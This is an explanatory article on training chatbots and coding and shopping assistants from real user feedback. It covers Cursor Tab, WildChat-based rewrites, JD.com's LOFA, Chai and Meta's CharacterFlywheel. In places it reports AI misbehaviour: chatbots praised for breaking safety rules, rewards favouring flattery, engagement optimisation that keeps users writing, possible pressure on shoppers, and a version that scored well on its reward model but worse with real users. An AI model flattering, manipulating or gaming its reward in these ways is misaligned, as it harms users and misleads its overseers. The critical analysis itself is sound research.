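Cursor had used the approach earlier on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and a round of training takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, $-0.25$ if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

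$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to keep quiet, without a separate filter to block poor suggestions.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. The benefit is that they would be interrupted by about 21 fewer bad suggestions.

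A score of zero for doing nothing works well here because a programmer loses very little when the model stays silent. Composer exploited a similar safe option with its clarifying questions, but its users had asked it to do something.

### Learning from what users write

A developer can learn from a click or a deleted edit that something was wrong, but users who complain in writing often explain what it was. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such messages from WildChat, using two methods they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction.

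In *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises a reply using the user's follow-up, such as a request for more detail. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the original. *User-based rewards* cover requests that got no useful follow-up. A language model summarises each user's preferences from their past conversations. The model in training writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and the worst to form a pair.

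Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and used OpenAI's o3 to judge its replies against ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often Llama's replies won.

| Training | Suited to the user | Followed the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's follow-up | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
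| General reward model | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the 19.5 points that user-guided rewrites gained overall did not depend on feedback. Rewriting replies without seeing the user's complaint gained 13.8 points, and seeing the complaint added the other 5.7. Knowing the user's preferences added 3.4 points over a general reward model, and had a larger effect on how well replies suited the user.

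Ten people also compared 50 pairs of replies each. In 73 to 74% of comparisons, they preferred the trained models to the original Llama. They didn't compare these models with the versions trained without feedback, so the result confirms that the training helped, but not that users' messages were the reason.

User-guided rewrites also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated, and they only pointed out the step in a mathematical solution that human annotators had marked as wrong.

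Jin and colleagues used old conversations that people had held with ChatGPT, and did not test a live loop in which a deployed model learns from its own conversations. They kept the users' messages but had Llama write new assistant replies to fit around them, so a complaint in the training data was originally about a different reply by a different model. They expect much larger gains from a live loop, which would at least remove this mismatch.

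### Sparse praise and noisy complaints

Real users give more feedback than ratings suggest. In WildChat, Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of users' messages were further attempts at a request, with some feedback included, and that this share rose to 83% after the fifth turn. Praise was rare, at 1.25%, so a system that learns only from positive reactions discards nearly everything users say about its replies.

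The rest is hard to use. User-guided rewrites raised the overall score by more than 20 points when they were filtered for quality, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. The filter dropped poor-quality examples and revisions that a reward model scored below the original reply. The Cambridge telephone researchers had similarly discarded ratings that didn't match an objective check. Here the check was a reward model's score, which is not objective, so the assistant learned from users mainly where that score supported their feedback.

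In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined the noise more closely by labelling every follow-up in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They also used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback automatically. It detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any.

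Praise could also be misleading. In LMSYS, many of the messages that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Han and colleagues had a related problem at Meta, where their model for predicting users' heart reactions gave refusals low scores even when refusing was right. Removing such examples from its training data made little difference, so they relied on a separate safety reward to correct the problem.

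Liu and colleagues then compared several ways of training on logged conversations. This table gives the WildChat results for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new replies in the last three rows.

| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | −19 |
| Original replies, labelled by praise or criticism | 5.1 | 12 |
| New replies to randomly chosen messages | 6.0 | 56 |
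| New replies where users had complained, complaint hidden | 5.8 | 52 |
| New replies where users had complained, complaint shown | 6.3 | 32 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint improved results on short questions but made them much worse on longer tasks. For WildBench, the best data came from a stronger model and did not use the users' feedback.

One likely reason is that a follow-up often adds a new request instead of pointing out a fault. Someone who asks for a chart and then for a label on the y-axis may have had no complaint about the first version. Training the model to include the label from the start teaches it to guess at things nobody has requested, and WildBench's detailed requests leave little to guess. The paper's comparisons on LMSYS fit this explanation. When a reward model was given only the original request, it scored the reply written using the follow-up higher than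 the one written without it 19% of the time. When it was given the follow-up too, the figure rose to 48%.

### Purchases and corrections in a shopping assistant

A user's correction can also train a model without anyone choosing a better reply. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user wants a one-word yes or no and complains when the assistant gives a longer answer. With the complaint in its context, the same model would assign lower probabilities to the unwanted words. Comparing its probabilities with and without the complaint therefore gives a score for every token of the original reply.

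*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a reward based on purchases. Its method, LOFA, uses logs from the shopping assistant of the Chinese retailer JD.com and has two stages.

The first stage uses about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model reads the conversation and the products that the search tool found, then ranks its recommendations. GRPO rewards it for putting the product the customer bought near the top. With one correct product at position $k$, the reward is

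$$r = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} \quad \text{for } k \le 10,$$

so first place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. A product outside the top ten earns nothing, and a badly formatted answer earns $-1$.

The second stage uses customers' next messages, whether or not they bought anything. A language model sorts these messages by type and explains what was wrong with the assistant's reply. LOFA discards messages that merely change the subject. About two-thirds of the usable messages stated a requirement that the assistant could have worked out for itself. Others criticised the assistant for ignoring a stated requirement, rejected its suggestions without giving a reason, or compared products.

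The model then plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the conversation so far, $C$, and writes a reply $\hat a$ of $N$ tokens. As the teacher, it also sees $F$, which contains the original reply, the customer's reaction and the explanation. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, \hat a_{<j})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid C, F, \hat a_{<j})\big)\right].$$

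Zhang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on other sessions from the same logs and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether a new reply dealt with the customer's objection.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Objection resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Corrections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
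| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Purchase feedback and correction feedback each mostly improved what they measured, which is a good argument for using both. The model learned almost nothing about answering objections from purchases, and corrections barely affected its rankings.

No customer used the trained model. People had bought these products after talking to the original assistant, which presumably influenced their choices, so some of the improvement may come from predicting the old assistant's recommendations. The judge also seems lenient. In one published example, a customer will accept only clothes that can arrive the same day. The trained model's reply states that it has filtered for this, but its first two suggestions come from the same brands as sets the original assistant had listed for next-day delivery. They may be different products, but the reply gives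 no delivery dates for them, and the judge still counted the objection as resolved.

Rewarding purchases risks training a model to pressure customers into buying. The first stage of LOFA limits this risk because the customer has already bought the product, so the model can't increase its reward by applying pressure. It could do so in a live loop that rewarded purchases. Even with logged conversations, the first stage discards sessions without a sale, which excludes customers who took good advice and bought nothing. The second stage gives the teacher the purchase outcome, and the delivery example treats leaving without buying as a complete rejection of the recommendation, though the customer might have found the clothes in a nearby shop. The reward also doesn't account for price, returns or whether anyone needed the product. A retailer could add returns and later complaints to the reward,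 but these arrive weeks after the conversation.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Companion chatbots have no sale to make and often no task to complete, so developers have tended to measure how much people use them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) measured engagement at Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They trained a small reward model to predict users' behaviour from logged conversations. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

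This was not reinforcement learning, because the chatbot's own weights stayed the same. It was also a fairly gentle form of optimisation, since choosing the best of four can make a reply at most four times as likely as before. The effect on users was large all the same. Irvine and colleagues followed new users for 30 days with three versions of the reward:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
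|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most had the smallest benefit for user retention. These two measures of engagement can therefore favour different behaviour, and neither shows whether users benefited from the extra time. Users count as engaged even if they keep writing because the chatbot has misunderstood them or because they can't stop.

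Explicit ratings were less useful. The app requested them for 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings users gave were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings produced no clear increase in conversation length.

Irvine and colleagues also deliberately delayed replies and found that an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. People's reactions to a reply therefore depend partly on how quickly it arrives. Composer became about 10% faster during Cursor's test, which could explain some of the fall in messages expressing dissatisfaction.

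Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* pursued the same goal with reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues released eight versions after the public launch, between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12. It won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor when scored by the reward model trained on users' conversations, the highest win rate of any version, but only 43.7% when scored by a second reward model trained on internal conversations. Among real users, use per active person fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' results, as a warning.

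Unlike Cursor, Nie and colleagues decided against using users' reactions directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to save their thumbs up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, even a useful one. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Users also often gave a thumbs up, like a heart, at the end of a conversation, so the reward would have favoured polite farewells and flattery. The researchers instead based the main reward on annotators' preferences, and used predictions of users' behaviour only to help choose examples for supervised training.

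Training on fresh conversations can reinforce a model's stylistic habits even when the reward is neutral toward them. When Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier turns, which previous versions of it had written. The team now removes such habits from the conversations before training on them.
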